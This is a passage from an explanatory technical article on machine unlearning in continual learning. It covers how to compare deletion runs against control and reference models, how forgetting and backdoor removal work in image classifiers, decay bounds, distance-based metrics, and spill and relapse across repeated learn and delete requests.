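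Vahedifar and colleagues always deleted the same first-stage class but varied when the deletion request came. Accuracy on that class right after deletion was 17.6% when the request came after the second stage, 5.8% after the third and 2.2% after the fourth. Ordinary forgetting can't explain much of this trend, since accuracy on the class stayed at 97.3% without a request. But the 17.6% has a standard deviation of 22.3 points over three runs, so there may be no trend. A better test would delete several classes of each age and compare each one with the same class in a run without a request.

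### Two kinds of damage to the other classes

Deletion should not harm the retained classes, but in a stream some of them will do badly anyway. Hu and colleagues separate the two kinds of damage. Let $F(w)$ be the average loss of a network with weights $w$ on new images from the retained stages. Then

$$F(w^{\text{del}}) - F(w^{\text{best}}) = \underbrace{\big[F(w^{\text{del}}) - F(w^{\text{ref}})\big]}_{\text{damage from unlearning}} + \underbrace{\big[F(w^{\text{ref}}) - F(w^{\text{best}})\big]}_{\text{damage from staged training}}$$

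where $w^{\text{del}}$ is the network after deletion, $w^{\text{ref}}$ is the sequential reference and $w^{\text{best}}$ is the single set of weights that does best on all retained stages together.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that average accuracy on the other nine original employees is 80% with joint training, 45% in the sequential reference and 38% in the deletion run. The deletion run is 42 points below joint training, but 35 of those points come from learning in stages and 7 from the deletion. Comparing the deletion run only with joint training would make the procedure look six times as harmful as it was.

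Hu and colleagues study a training method that penalises the distance between the new weights and those from the previous stage. A strong penalty helps the network remember its old classes, but it can also make unlearning less accurate, plausibly because it also preserves the influence of the deleted stage. The best penalty for learning in stages may therefore differ considerably from the best penalty for unlearning.

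The no-request control is a less suitable baseline for the retained classes because it has a harder task. It has to choose among all the employees, including person 7, while the reference has one fewer option. If the control mistakes some photographs of person 3 for person 7, removing person 7 as an option will correct a few of these errors without improving the network. Ignoring output 7 in every run when scoring the retained classes removes this difference and requires no additional training.

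### Influence that an older network passes on

As explained earlier, distillation can carry information about person 7 forward even after the company has erased every photograph of that person.

Masking class 7 in the previous network's output stops the updated network from learning to answer "person 7", but the previous network's preferences among the retained classes still reflect the deleted images. Suppose the previous network gives a photograph of person 14 a probability of 0.7 for person 3 and 0.1 for person 7, with 0.2 spread over the remaining original employees. Masking removes person 7 and raises person 3 to $0.7/0.9$, or 0.78. The updated network learns from this 0.78, whereas a network that had never seen person 7 might have given person 3 a probability of 0.6. Vahedifar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method, which uses a masked copy of the previous network.

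Their experiments also show how strongly distillation can affect the result. The method changes the weights that matter for the forget class, then repairs the network by distilling from the masked copy on a small set of retained images. The table gives accuracy on the forget class right after deletion in the five-stage experiment.

| Version of the method | Accuracy on the deleted class |
|---|---|
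| Full method | 5.8% |
| Without resetting the weights that serve only the forget class | 5.2% |
| Without gradient ascent on the shared weights | 7.1% |
| Copy not masked during repair | 95.0% |
| No repair at all | 96.0% |

Omitting either step meant to remove the class made almost no difference, while omitting the repair left accuracy at 96.0%. This suggests that accuracy fell mainly because distillation taught the network not to choose the class. Accuracy after deletion also fell from 62.9% when the repair used 1% of the retained images to 0% when it used 25%, which fits this explanation. Vahedifar and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and the figures don't measure how much the features changed.

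The logits that DER++ stores raise a similar problem. A stored photograph of person 3 may come with a score for person 7, and its other scores come from a network that had trained on person 7. Deleting person 7's photographs does not remove these scores.

The never-trained reference accounts for this influence only if every earlier version it distils from, and every logit in its buffer, comes from its own run. Taking them from the original run would let person 7's data influence the reference. To measure how much distillation contributes, the engineer could add a fifth run that performs the deletion and then takes its distillation targets from the reference. If its probe scored 62% instead of 70%, distillation during the later stages would be responsible for 8 of the 15 points of remaining influence.

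### An output that the reference never learned to use

The never-trained reference scores 0% on class 7 because it has no output for the class, or has one it was never trained to use. We therefore can't infer anything about its features from this score. In the comparison by Vahedifar and colleagues, the network had to choose between only two classes, so random guessing would have scored 50%. The never-trained reference still scored 0%, presumably because it had only seen the other class of the pair.

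Other methods leave no output to test. Adhikari and colleagues could not report CLPU's accuracy on deleted classes, because it discards the whole network that had learned them. Without that score, CLPU can't be ranked above or below a method that scores 3%.

One fair way to compare outputs is to ignore class 7 in every run, rescale the remaining probabilities and check how the networks classify person 7's photographs. An earlier example used the same idea with networks trained without automobiles, which mostly classified automobiles as trucks. When classes arrive in stages, however, the expected answer may not be the most similar class. A reference with a strong bias towards recent classes might classify person 7 as someone added recently, even if person 3 looks more like them. The expected answers therefore have to come from the sequential reference, not a jointly trained network.

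The missing output can also distort relearning tests. Vahedifar and colleagues ran such a test by training each network for one pass over the deleted class's images, together with images of other classes. These are the accuracies on the deleted class afterwards:

| Experiment | Deleted class after unlearning | Never-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained once | 95.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, trained once | 0% | 0% |
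| CIFAR-10, five stages | 76–99% | 76–99% |

(The last row gives the range over all versions of the method and the never-trained network.)

In the first experiment, both networks scored 0% before relearning, and the test separated them completely. This is good evidence that the networks differed, but not necessarily in their features. Training had only pushed down the class's output in the network never trained on that class, so that network may have needed more steps to raise the score. In the second experiment, neither network relearned the class, possibly because one pass over a CIFAR-100 class involves only a tenth as many images. In the third, every network relearned the class, including the one that had never seen it.

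All three problems have fairly simple remedies. Each network should get a new, identically initialised output for class 7 before relearning begins, and the engineer should record accuracy after 1, 2, 5, 10 and more steps instead of once at the end. The result is the gap between the deletion run's accuracy curve and the reference's. A high score alone proves little, because Dehghani and colleagues partly "restored" classes even in networks that had never trained on them.

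### How many runs are enough?

Two runs of the same procedure can end with very different scores. In one of the variants that Vahedifar and colleagues tested, accuracy on the deleted class at the end of the stream averaged 14.1% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 24.5 points. Two runs at 0% and one at 42% would produce about those figures. In that case, an engineer who ran the procedure only once could have seen 0% and concluded that the deletion was perfect.

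If individual runs have a standard deviation $s$, the difference between the averages of two groups of $n$ independent runs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}}$$

The full method's final accuracy had a standard deviation of about 7 points. With three runs per group, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be 5.7 points. The request's 9-point effect in the invented example would then be less than twice the standard error, and the 3 points of remaining influence would be undetectable. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 98 runs per group.

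Sharing part of the training is much cheaper. The control, the buffer-only run and the deletion run are identical until the request, so the engineer can train one network up to that point and continue from three copies. Whatever luck the early stages involved then affects all three scores in a similar way and partly cancels out. If the scores of paired runs have a correlation of $r$, the formula becomes

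$$\sqrt{\frac{2s^2(1-r)}{n}}$$

With $r = 0.8$ and three pairs, the standard error falls from 5.7 to 2.6 points. Pairing helps less with the never-trained reference because its training differs starting at the stage in which person 7 first appeared, but it can still use the same random seed and class order.

The reference also needs several runs because there is no single correct network to match. Liu, Liu and Stone train five networks with the deletion and five reference networks without the data, then check whether distances between the two groups exceed distances among the references. In the study by Huang, Cheng and colleagues, even the jointly trained baseline had a distance of 0.22, presumably because separately trained networks never match exactly. A deletion run whose distance from the reference is no larger than this baseline's gives no sign that the deleted data still has an influence.

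### What the controls cost

Consider a stream of ten stages with a request after the third, for a class that the network learned in the first. If one stage of training is the unit of cost and the runs share their early stages where possible, the controls add up as follows:

| Training | Stages |
|---|---|
| Deletion run | 10 |
| No-request control, from a copy made at the request | 7 |
| Buffer-only run, from a copy made at the request | 7 |
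| Never-trained reference | 10 |
| All four | 34 |
| All four, repeated with five seeds | 170 |

The full comparison takes as much compute as 17 complete streams. Testing ten first-stage classes this way would take as much as 125, because all ten can share the control, but each needs its own buffer-only run, deletion run and reference. Probes and relearning tests add little compute, since they train only a new output layer or run for only a few training steps.

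Attacks on individual images take much more computation. For U-LiRA, Vahedifar and colleagues train 16 extra networks and include each deleted image in the training data of eight of them. They train each network only once, but in the ten-stage stream each of the 16 would have to go through every stage and the deletion, which adds 160 stages.

If only one control can be run, the choice depends on the question. Person 7 wants to know whether their photographs still influence the network, which only a comparison with the never-trained reference can show. A researcher who claims that a new deletion procedure works also needs the no-request control, since ordinary forgetting could otherwise explain the result. The reference takes less extra training when the class arrived late, because it can reuse all the earlier stages. But the ambiguity matters least for these classes, because they have had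 little time to be forgotten.

A company can rarely run these controls for an actual request. The no-request control would require it to keep training on person 7's photographs after that person asked for them to be deleted. The never-trained reference requires the original photographs of everyone else, which a company that trains in stages may no longer have. If it still has them and can afford the training, it could use the reference model at the front door instead of an unlearning procedure. The controls are therefore mainly useful for testing a procedure in advance, on public data and on a stream as similar as possible to the company's own.

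## Can ordinary forgetting count as unlearning?

The definition of exact unlearning concerns the final model, not how the company produced it. If networks that learned class 7 and then forgot it had the same distribution as networks that never trained on class 7, the company could delete person 7's photographs, leave the network unchanged and still meet the definition. Unprotected networks may sometimes come close to meeting this condition. In the experiments by Hess and colleagues described earlier, networks that had trained on a stage and networks that had skipped it eventually had nearly the same probe accuracy on that stage's classes. Other researchers have deliberately used forgetting to unlearn with little computation.

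### Fine-tuning the last layers

*Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) proposed two simple methods that need only the retained data. Both freeze the early layers and train the last $k$. EU-k, for "exact unlearning", restarts those layers from random weights. CF-k, for "catastrophic forgetting", continues from their current weights and relies on the network forgetting what it learned from the deleted images as it trains without them. CF-k made half as many passes over the data as EU-k, so it took about half as long.

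Removing a whole class turned out to be a poor way to compare unlearning methods. In a network with 110 layers, retraining only the last layer from scratch matched full retraining on Goel and colleagues' measures of how much information about the deleted images remained. A new output layer that never trains on airplanes is unlikely to predict "airplane", even though the 109 layers below it are unchanged.

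They therefore designed a harder test, the interclass confusion test. For CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

1. Take 2,000 of the 4,000 training images of cats and 2,000 of the 4,000 of dogs.
2. Swap their labels, so that these cats count as dogs and these dogs as cats.
3. Train a network on the whole dataset, including the mislabelled images.
4. Ask the unlearning method to remove the 4,000 mislabelled images.
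5. Count how many cats the network still calls dogs, and how many dogs it still calls cats.

Half of the cat labels and half of the dog labels are wrong, so the network can't reliably learn to tell cats from dogs and can only memorise which image has which label. Replacing the output layer doesn't fix this, because the features beneath it don't separate the two animals well. The count on the 4,000 mislabelled images shows how much of the memorisation remains, and the count on test images shows whether the network also confuses cats and dogs in new images.

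The table gives the number of confused images for CF-k. The CIFAR-100 version swaps labels between maple trees and oak trees.

| Network | Cats and dogs: 4,000 deleted images | Cats and dogs: 2,000 test images | Trees: 400 deleted images | Trees: 200 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 3,016 | 927 | 395 | 70 |
| CF-k, last 10 layers | 1,226 | 335 | 325 | 57 |
| CF-k, last 50 layers | 569 | 229 | 86 | 36 |
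| Retrained from scratch | 390 | 184 | 64 | 31 |

Even the retrained network confuses some cats with dogs, so the target isn't zero confusion. On the deleted images of cats and dogs, fine-tuning the last 50 layers closed 93% of the gap between the original and the retrained network, while fine-tuning the last 10 closed 68%. For each $k$, CF-k removed nearly as much as EU-k in this test.

This is the best evidence for forgetting as an unlearning method, but CF-k had two advantages that a class-incremental network lacks. It trained on all the retained data, and those data contradicted what it had to forget. The other 4,000 images of cats and dogs had correct labels, so every pass over them taught the network the distinction that the swapped labels had obscured. In the door classifier, photographs of newcomers only teach the network that other people are not person 7, which doesn't contradict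 anything it learned about person 7's face.

CF-k also did worse than EU-k when the request covered a whole class. Goel and colleagues deleted one class from a five-class subset of CIFAR-10 and applied both methods to the last ten layers of a smaller network. After CF-k, the network still gave 15.6% of the deleted images their old label, compared with 2.0% after EU-k and none after full retraining. One likely reason is that CF-k keeps the deleted class's output weights. Training on the retained images lowers that class's score only through shared features, and this effect weakens as training continues. CF-k took 5.2 seconds, EU-k 10.8 and full retraining 12.3, so EU-k saved little time over full retraining.

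Goel and colleagues regard passing their test as necessary for handling arbitrary deletions but not sufficient, since a method that passes may still leave other traces. When they replaced the whole second half of a network, they couldn't tell whether most of the information was gone or the test had stopped detecting it.

### Forgetting aimed at a backdoor

Researchers have also used forgetting against backdoors. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds training images that contain a trigger, such as a small patch in one corner, and labels them all as one chosen class. The trained network behaves normally on ordinary images but predicts that class whenever the trigger is present.

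Further training on clean images may never remove a backdoor. Suppose one feature responds only to the trigger, and the attacker's class has a weight of 3 on it. The feature is zero for every clean image, so any amount of training on clean images leaves the weight at 3, unless weight decay shrinks it. Training on a correctly labeled image that contains the trigger would lower the weight at once.

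Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, turn this into a condition on the training data. They treat the history of the network as three tasks: learning the clean data, learning the backdoor and unlearning the backdoor. In a simplified model where the network's output depends linearly on its weights, forgetting on an old input $x$ is the squared size of

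$$\nabla_\theta f_0(x) \cdot (\theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}})$$

where $\nabla_\theta f_0(x)$ is how the output for $x$ responds to each weight. Training therefore causes the most forgetting when it moves the weights along directions that matter for the old input, and none when it moves them at right angles to those directions. The unlearning task should oppose the backdoor as directly as possible and be at right angles to the clean task.

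The defender usually doesn't know the trigger, so Zhu and colleagues search for a substitute. They take a small set of clean images and look for slight changes that make the backdoored network give the attacker's label, though a clean network would still recognise the object. They then train the backdoored network to give these altered images their true labels. They don't have a clean network either, so the method alternates between improving the altered images and improving its estimate of a clean network.

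They tested the result with a retuning attack, in which an attacker briefly fine-tunes the repaired network on data that include a few images with the trigger. Clean networks resist this attack well, so a rapid return of the backdoor suggests that some of it had survived. These are averages over ten kinds of backdoor in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where attack success is the share of triggered images that get the attacker's label:

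| Method | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success after removal | Attack success after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 90.3% | 97.0% | – |
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% |
| ANP | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuning with the real trigger | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

SAU, an earlier method that also trains on altered images, looks fairly successful until the retuning attack, when most of the backdoor returns. The new method comes close to the results in the last row, where the defender has the attacker's own images. But it lowers clean accuracy by about six points, and it does worse when the backdoor and the clean classes share many features. One such attack, SIG, succeeded 33.8% of the time after retuning.

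Forgetting can remove something quite thoroughly if someone chooses the training data for that purpose. But nobody chooses newcomers for how well their faces overlap with person 7's, so the network may retain whatever it encodes about person 7 in features the newcomers lack, just as it retained the weight on the trigger.

### How quickly a stage's influence fades

Hu and colleagues derived a guarantee for forgetting that nobody directs. Their network learns each stage by minimising the average loss $F_t$ on the stage's data plus a penalty on moving away from the previous weights:

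$$w_t = \arg\min_w \; F_t(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w_{t-1}\rVert^2$$

Suppose, for example, that a network has a single weight $w$ and that its loss at stage $t$ is $\tfrac12(w - c_t)^2$, so each stage pulls the weight towards its own target $c_t$. With $\lambda = 1$, the new weight is halfway between the old weight and the target. The weight starts at 0, the targets are 1, 0.6 and 0.2, and the unlearning request concerns stage 1.

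| | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight with all stages | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.375 |
| Weight without stage 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Each later stage halves the difference, whatever its target.

The general argument has two steps. First, the minimum of the objective at stage $s$ satisfies

$$\nabla F_s(w_s) = \lambda\,(w_{s-1} - w_s)$$

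If the gradient's length never exceeds $L$, stage $s$ can't have moved the weights by more than $L/\lambda$. Second, write the same condition at a later stage $i$ for the original run and for the never-trained reference, and subtract one from the other. The difference $d_i$ between the two sets of weights then obeys

$$d_i = \lambda\,(H_i + \lambda I)^{-1} d_{i-1}$$

where $H_i$ describes how the loss curves between the two runs. If the curvature is at least $\mu$ in every direction, each later stage multiplies the difference by at most $\rho = \lambda/(\mu+\lambda)$. For a single deleted stage, the distance after stage $t$ is therefore

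$$\lVert w_t - w_t^{\text{ref}} \rVert \;\le\; \frac{L}{\lambda}\,\rho^{\,t-s}$$

With several deletions, the bounds for the deleted stages add up, and the exponent counts only the later stages that remain in the reference.

The penalty $\lambda$ has opposite effects on the two factors, as these values for $L = \mu = 1$ show:

| Later stages | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.111 |
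| 1 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.081 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.073 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.039 |

With a strong penalty, each stage changes the weights only a little, but the change lasts longer. The strong penalty gives the better guarantee if a deletion request comes soon after the stage, but the weak penalty is better once four or more stages have followed.

The decay affects both the data that someone wants removed and the data that everyone wants to keep. The network learned person 7 in the same stage as nine other people, and $\rho^{t-s}$ shrinks that stage's whole contribution. In a class-incremental stream, later stages contain no data from the other nine, so the guarantee for person 7 becomes stronger only as the network loses what it learned from everyone in the first stage. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between forgetting and retention.

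A short distance between weights isn't enough for unlearning by itself. Goel and colleagues construct pairs of networks with nearly identical weights and test errors, only one of which resists small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs. Hu and colleagues therefore add random noise to the weights before publishing them. If $\gamma$ is the bound on the distance, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of

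$$\sigma = \gamma\,\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

which makes the published network satisfy the definition of approximate unlearning with those values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. With their settings of $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, $\sigma$ is about two thirds of $\gamma$. That is a lot of noise, because $\gamma$ bounds the distance over all the weights together, while every single weight gets noise of this size. With the 419,684 trainable weights in their main experiment, the noise as a whole is about 430 times as long as $\gamma$.

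In the basic version, the guarantee covers only the published copy. The company continues training from the noiseless weights, which may still contain information about person 7. Hu and colleagues also give a version that continues from the noisy weights. This protects the internal model too, but the noise needed grows with every request.

### When the influence needn't fade

The decay depends on $\mu$ being positive, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl. A neural network's loss usually curves downwards in some directions. If $\mu$ is negative, $\rho$ exceeds 1 and the bound grows with every stage.

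For a single weight with the loss $-0.4w^2$, whose curvature is −0.8, and $\lambda = 1$, minimising the loss plus the penalty gives $w_t = 5w_{t-1}$. Two runs that start at 0.01 and 0.02 end the stage at 0.05 and 0.10, so the difference between them grows fivefold. The loss pushes the two weights apart, and the penalty only pulls each one back toward its own starting point. With $\lambda = 9$, the difference still grows by about 10% per stage. The formula requires $\lambda$ to be larger than $-\mu$. The bound describes the worst direction, so the difference between two real networks may still shrink.

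Hu and colleagues' main experiment falls into this case. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 in 30 stages and estimated $\mu$ at −0.8, so their theorem doesn't guarantee any decay. They compared "natural forgetting", which makes no correction to the weights before adding noise, with a method that uses the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's curvatures. That method records each stage's weight change and Hessian. When a deletion request arrives, it calculates how much of the deleted stage's weight change should remain after the later stages, and subtracts it. In the earlier example with targets 1, 0.6 and 0.2, stage 1 moved the weight by 0.5, and each of the two later stages halved what remained of that change, leaving 0.125. Subtracting 0.125 from the final weight of 0.375 gives 0.25, exactly the weight of the reference.

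These are the results after requests to delete 13 of the 30 stages:

| Method | Distance from retrained weights | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 0 | 951 s | 932 MB |
| Natural forgetting | 0.0835 | 261 s | 974 MB |
| Hessian method | 0.0087 | 269 s | 5,679 MB |
| Hessian method with a simpler curvature estimate | 0.0094 | 284 s | 1,130 MB |
| Hessian method that discards older records | 0.0463 | 265 s | 2,232 MB |

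Natural forgetting left the weights almost ten times as far from the retrained network's weights as the Hessian method did. The last row shows a compromise that corrects only for recent stages and leaves older ones to natural forgetting.

Even the 0.0835 is probably small because the penalty was strong, not because influence faded. When $\rho$ exceeds 1, the bound for a single deleted stage is at least $L/\lambda$. In a related run, Hu and colleagues estimated $L$ at 1.17 and calculated a bound of 0.0899 for natural forgetting, so $\lambda$ was at least 13, enough to stop any stage from moving the weights far. The researchers also found that increasing $\lambda$ brought the network closer to the retrained one but reduced its accuracy even without deletions.

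The stages in this experiment weren't class-incremental either. Each contained images from 80 to 100 of the 100 classes, and training changed only the last three layers on top of a frozen, pretrained network. Deleting a stage therefore removed some images of many classes, but the network still learned nearly all of those classes from other stages. A stage's influence could fade without the network losing much knowledge. The conflict should be much stronger in a stream where each class appears in only one stage.

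### Immediate and undetectable

Ordinary forgetting may not meet two requirements for deletion, which are that it be immediate and undetectable. Liu and colleagues illustrate them with a household robot that someone teaches to help with a course of medical treatment. After recovering, the person expects a visit from a friend and doesn't want the robot to show any sign that the treatment took place. The robot has to forget the task before the visit, and the friend must not be able to tell that it ever learned it.

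Natural forgetting fails the first requirement almost by definition. In the bound by Hu and colleagues, a stage's influence is at its full $L/\lambda$ when an unlearning request comes immediately after training on that stage, because no later stages have reduced it.

To test the second requirement, Liu and colleagues use the comparison described earlier between five unlearned networks and five never-trained references. They compare the networks' predicted probabilities on test images of the deleted tasks using the Jensen-Shannon distance, whose usual form is

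$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12 \text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, m) + \tfrac12 \text{KL}(q \,\Vert\, m)}, \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q)$$

Here $\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, m) = \sum_o p_o \log_2(p_o/m_o)$. The distance is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions that do not overlap. The ten pairs of references give the in-group distances, and the 25 pairs of one unlearned network and one reference give the across-group distances. If unlearning were exact, both sets of distances would come from the same distribution.

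Two summary scores follow. The JS-ratio is the gap between the two averages divided by the in-group average, so lower is better. The in-range rate is the share of across-group distances that are no larger than the largest in-group distance, so higher is better. On Split CIFAR-100, with five tasks of twenty classes, the results were:

| Method | In-group distance | Across-group distance | JS-ratio | In-range rate | Accuracy on retained tasks |
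|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 0.44 | 1.09 | 1.47 | 0 | 44.3% |
| EWC | 0.63 | 1.27 | 1.02 | 0 | 45.4% |
| LwF | 0.39 | 1.06 | 1.71 | 0 | 61.3% |
| Plain replay | 0.51 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 0 | 61.7% |
| DER++ | 0.31 | 0.70 | 1.24 | 0 | 66.7% |
| CLPU-DER++ | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 63.9% |

(Some distances exceed 1, so Liu and colleagues must have used a different scale from the usual one. Comparisons within the table are still possible.)

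With sequential training, the unlearned networks were more than twice as far from the references as the references were from each other. None of its 25 across-group distances fell within the in-group range, so anyone with a few references for comparison could tell which networks had learned the deleted tasks. Only CLPU-DER++ passed, and it doesn't rely on forgetting, because it confines each deletable task to a separate network. (*Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning* (2025) pursues a similar idea with sparse subnetworks inside a single network.)

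### Scores that reward noisy learners

Both summary scores depend on how much the references vary, so a method can score better because its results are erratic. On Split CIFAR-10, EWC had the largest average across-group distance of all the methods tested, 0.20, yet its in-range rate of 0.76 was the best among methods that share one network between tasks. DER++ had an across-group distance of only 0.07 but an in-range rate of 0.60. EWC's references differed from each other by 0.14 on average and those of DER++ by 0.03, so distances could be much larger for EWC and still count as in range. The threshold is also the largest of only ten distances, so a single unusual reference can raise it.

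The JS-ratio can mislead in the same way. On a version of MNIST with shuffled pixels, networks trained with EWC were closer to their references (a distance of 0.65) than sequentially trained networks were (0.92). But EWC had the higher ratio, 13.73 against 4.47, because its references hardly differed from each other. Readers therefore need both raw distances as well as the scores.

A high in-range rate is informative when an observer has only these outputs, because natural variation can hide a trace. But the variation would hide less from someone who knew the random seed and could train a matching reference.

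### What the baselines did on request

These results don't measure ordinary forgetting alone, because when a request arrived, Liu and colleagues ran ten further passes of "algorithm-specific unlearn updates" for every method. For plain replay and DER++, these updates included the training towards uniform predictions mentioned earlier, which was meant to speed up forgetting. Liu and colleagues don't specify the updates for sequential training, EWC and LwF.

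Such training can itself create a large distance. Suppose a reference that never learned the task gives one of the twenty classes a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally, while the unlearned network gives every class 0.05. Their distance on the usual scale is 0.79 out of 1, even if the unlearned network retains nothing from the task. An observer could still notice the unusually even predictions, so the procedure would fail the requirement that deletion be undetectable, but because of the unlearning step rather than incomplete forgetting.

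The timing of the requests also matters. The networks learned tasks 1 to 4, trained on task 1 again, and then had to delete task 2. They then learned task 5 and had to delete it immediately. The distances are averages over both deletions. Task 2 had undergone several stages of ordinary forgetting and task 5 none, so half of each average comes from a deletion that ordinary forgetting couldn't have helped.

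A direct test would skip the unlearning step. After each later stage, it would use the same distances to compare two runs from the four-run comparison, the no-request control and the never-trained reference. If the control's distances from the references eventually fell into the in-group range, its outputs would give no sign that the network had ever learned the class. Someone would still have to check the features, and whether the other classes from the same stage had disappeared too. If the network uses replay, the run that only removes the stored photographs should replace the control, which would keep rehearsing the class it is supposed to forget.

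## What happens when a model learns and unlearns in turn?

The four-run comparison covers one deletion request. The company would receive many, with new employees joining in between, and every request changes weights that the network uses to recognize all the employees. Deleting person 12 might damage the network's recognition of person 3, and training it on a newcomer might restore its recognition of person 7, who was deleted months earlier.

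### One task through thirty requests

Adhikari and colleagues observed both effects on Tiny-ImageNet, split into twenty tasks of ten classes each. They generated a random sequence of thirty requests, each to learn or delete a task. The network had a separate output layer for each task, so guessing would score 10%. It learned with DER++, and deleting a task also removed its images from the replay buffer.

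They tried six methods for the deletions, all designed for models trained only once. Two were SCRUB and SalUn. A third, Bad Teacher, trains the network to imitate a randomly initialised one on the forget images. SSD shrinks weights that matter much more for the forget images than for the rest. GKT works with synthetic images, and JiT makes the outputs less sensitive to small changes in the forget images.

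The table follows task 0, which the network learned second.

| Requests | Accuracy on task 0 |
|---|---|
| Learn task 0 | Rises sharply |
| Delete task 3 | Falls sharply with all six methods |
| Learn task 9 | Partly recovers |
| Learn seven more tasks | Stays roughly stable |
| Delete tasks 17 and 7 | Falls twice more |
| Eight more requests, five of them deletions | Keeps falling and recovering |
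| Delete task 0 | Already near 10% with SSD, GKT and SCRUB; falls partway with Bad Teacher; hardly changes with SalUn and JiT |
| Delete three more tasks | Mostly stays the same |
| Learn five more tasks | Recovers with every method except SCRUB |

Eight other deletions came before task 0's. By then, three of the methods had already reduced the network to guessing on task 0, so accuracy couldn't show whether deleting task 0 had any effect. Low accuracy on a deleted task can therefore come from deleting other tasks, as well as from deleting that task or from ordinary forgetting.

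The recovery after task 9 came from replay, but the buffer no longer held images of task 0 during the final five tasks. Adhikari and colleagues suggest that some of those tasks resembled task 0, so learning them improved features that task 0 also needed. Alternatively, repeated deletions may have damaged features shared by all tasks, which any further learning would have repaired. Comparing the recovery after tasks similar and dissimilar to task 0 could help separate these explanations.

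### Spill and relapse

Adhikari and colleagues propose a measure for each effect. Let $a_i^t$ be the accuracy on task $t$ after request $i$. If request $u$ deletes task $f$, then

$$\text{spill} = \sum_{t \ne f} |a_{u-1}^t - a_u^t|, \qquad \text{relapse} = |a_u^f - a_{\text{end}}^f|$$

Suppose deleting task 3 lowers accuracy from 60% to 35% on task 0 and from 58% to 50% on task 9. The spill is 33 points. If task 0 scores 12% right after its own deletion and 30% at the end of the sequence, its relapse is 18 points. (Some published spill values are too small to be sums over all tasks, so they are probably averages per task.)

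These are the results on CIFAR-100 for fifteen requests, five of them deletions, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Retained tasks, at the end | Deleted tasks, at the end | Spill | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Teacher | 61.8% | 14.6% | 14.6 | 23.6 |
| SCRUB | 29.5% | 10.1% | 28.0 | 0.5 |
| SalUn | 66.6% | 44.9% | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| JiT | 65.9% | 43.9% | 12.2 | 10.7 |
| GKT | 57.1% | 10.7% | 33.0 | 16.6 |
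| SSD | 43.3% | 10.0% | 30.0 | 5.8 |
| UnCLe | 62.7% | 10.0% | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Both measures use absolute differences, so a further fall in accuracy after deletion counts as relapse. Bad Teacher has the highest relapse, 23.6 points, but its deleted tasks ended at an average accuracy of only 14.6%. Since accuracy can't start below zero, rises can explain at most 14.6 of those points, and at least 9 must come from further falls. Some of GKT's relapse must also come from falls.

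SalUn has the opposite problem, because it never removed most of the final accuracy on its deleted tasks. Those tasks ended at 44.9%, and relapse can explain at most 9.2 points of that, so they must have averaged at least 35.7% right after deletion. Adhikari and colleagues nevertheless attribute such high final scores to relapse. SCRUB's low relapse isn't a success, because the network had become poor at everything. Keeping the sign of the change, as in $a_{\text{end}}^f - a_u^f$, would at least separate recovery from further loss.

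### A network that generates other networks

UnCLe, in the last row, is Adhikari and colleagues' own method. It uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. Each task $t$ has an embedding $e_t$, a short list of numbers. The hypernetwork $H$, with weights $\phi$, turns this embedding into a complete image classifier for the task.

When it learns a new task, the loss includes a penalty for changing the classifiers it generates for the previous ones:

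$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\beta}{t-1}\sum_{s<t} \lVert H(e_s;\phi_{\text{old}}) - H(e_s;\phi)\rVert^2$$

The penalty needs only the old embeddings and a copy of the hypernetwork, so the system can discard the old images. To delete task $f$, UnCLe trains the hypernetwork to turn $e_f$ into noise, while a similar penalty protects the retained tasks:

$$L = \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert H(e_f;\phi) - z_i\rVert^2 + L_{\text{protect}}$$

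Each $z_i$ is a fresh set of random numbers with mean zero. Suppose the classifier had a single weight of 3 and the random numbers were 1 and −1. The average squared distance between the weight and these numbers would be $(4+16)/2 = 10$, and it would fall to 1 if the weight became 0. Minimising the average distance to the noise therefore moves the weights towards zero, until the classifier gives all ten classes nearly equal probabilities.

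Discarding only the embedding doesn't work as well. In a sequence of five datasets of digits, letters and clothing, Adhikari and colleagues replaced the embeddings of deleted tasks with random ones, and accuracy on those tasks was still 80.9%. The shared hypernetwork could still generate suitable weights.

UnCLe avoids nearly all spill and relapse on CIFAR-100, but those two measures don't show how much the deleted tasks would have faded anyway. The study's appendix gives final accuracies for some useful comparisons on the same sequence:

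| Network | Retained tasks | Deleted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| UnCLe | 62.7% | 10.0% |
| Hypernetwork that relies on later learning to forget | 60.5% | 62.8% |
| Fine-tuned on all retained data after each request | 72.4% | 55.4% |
| Retrained from scratch on all retained data | 62.9% | 9.7% |
| Hypernetwork retrained task by task | 23.8% | 9.7% |

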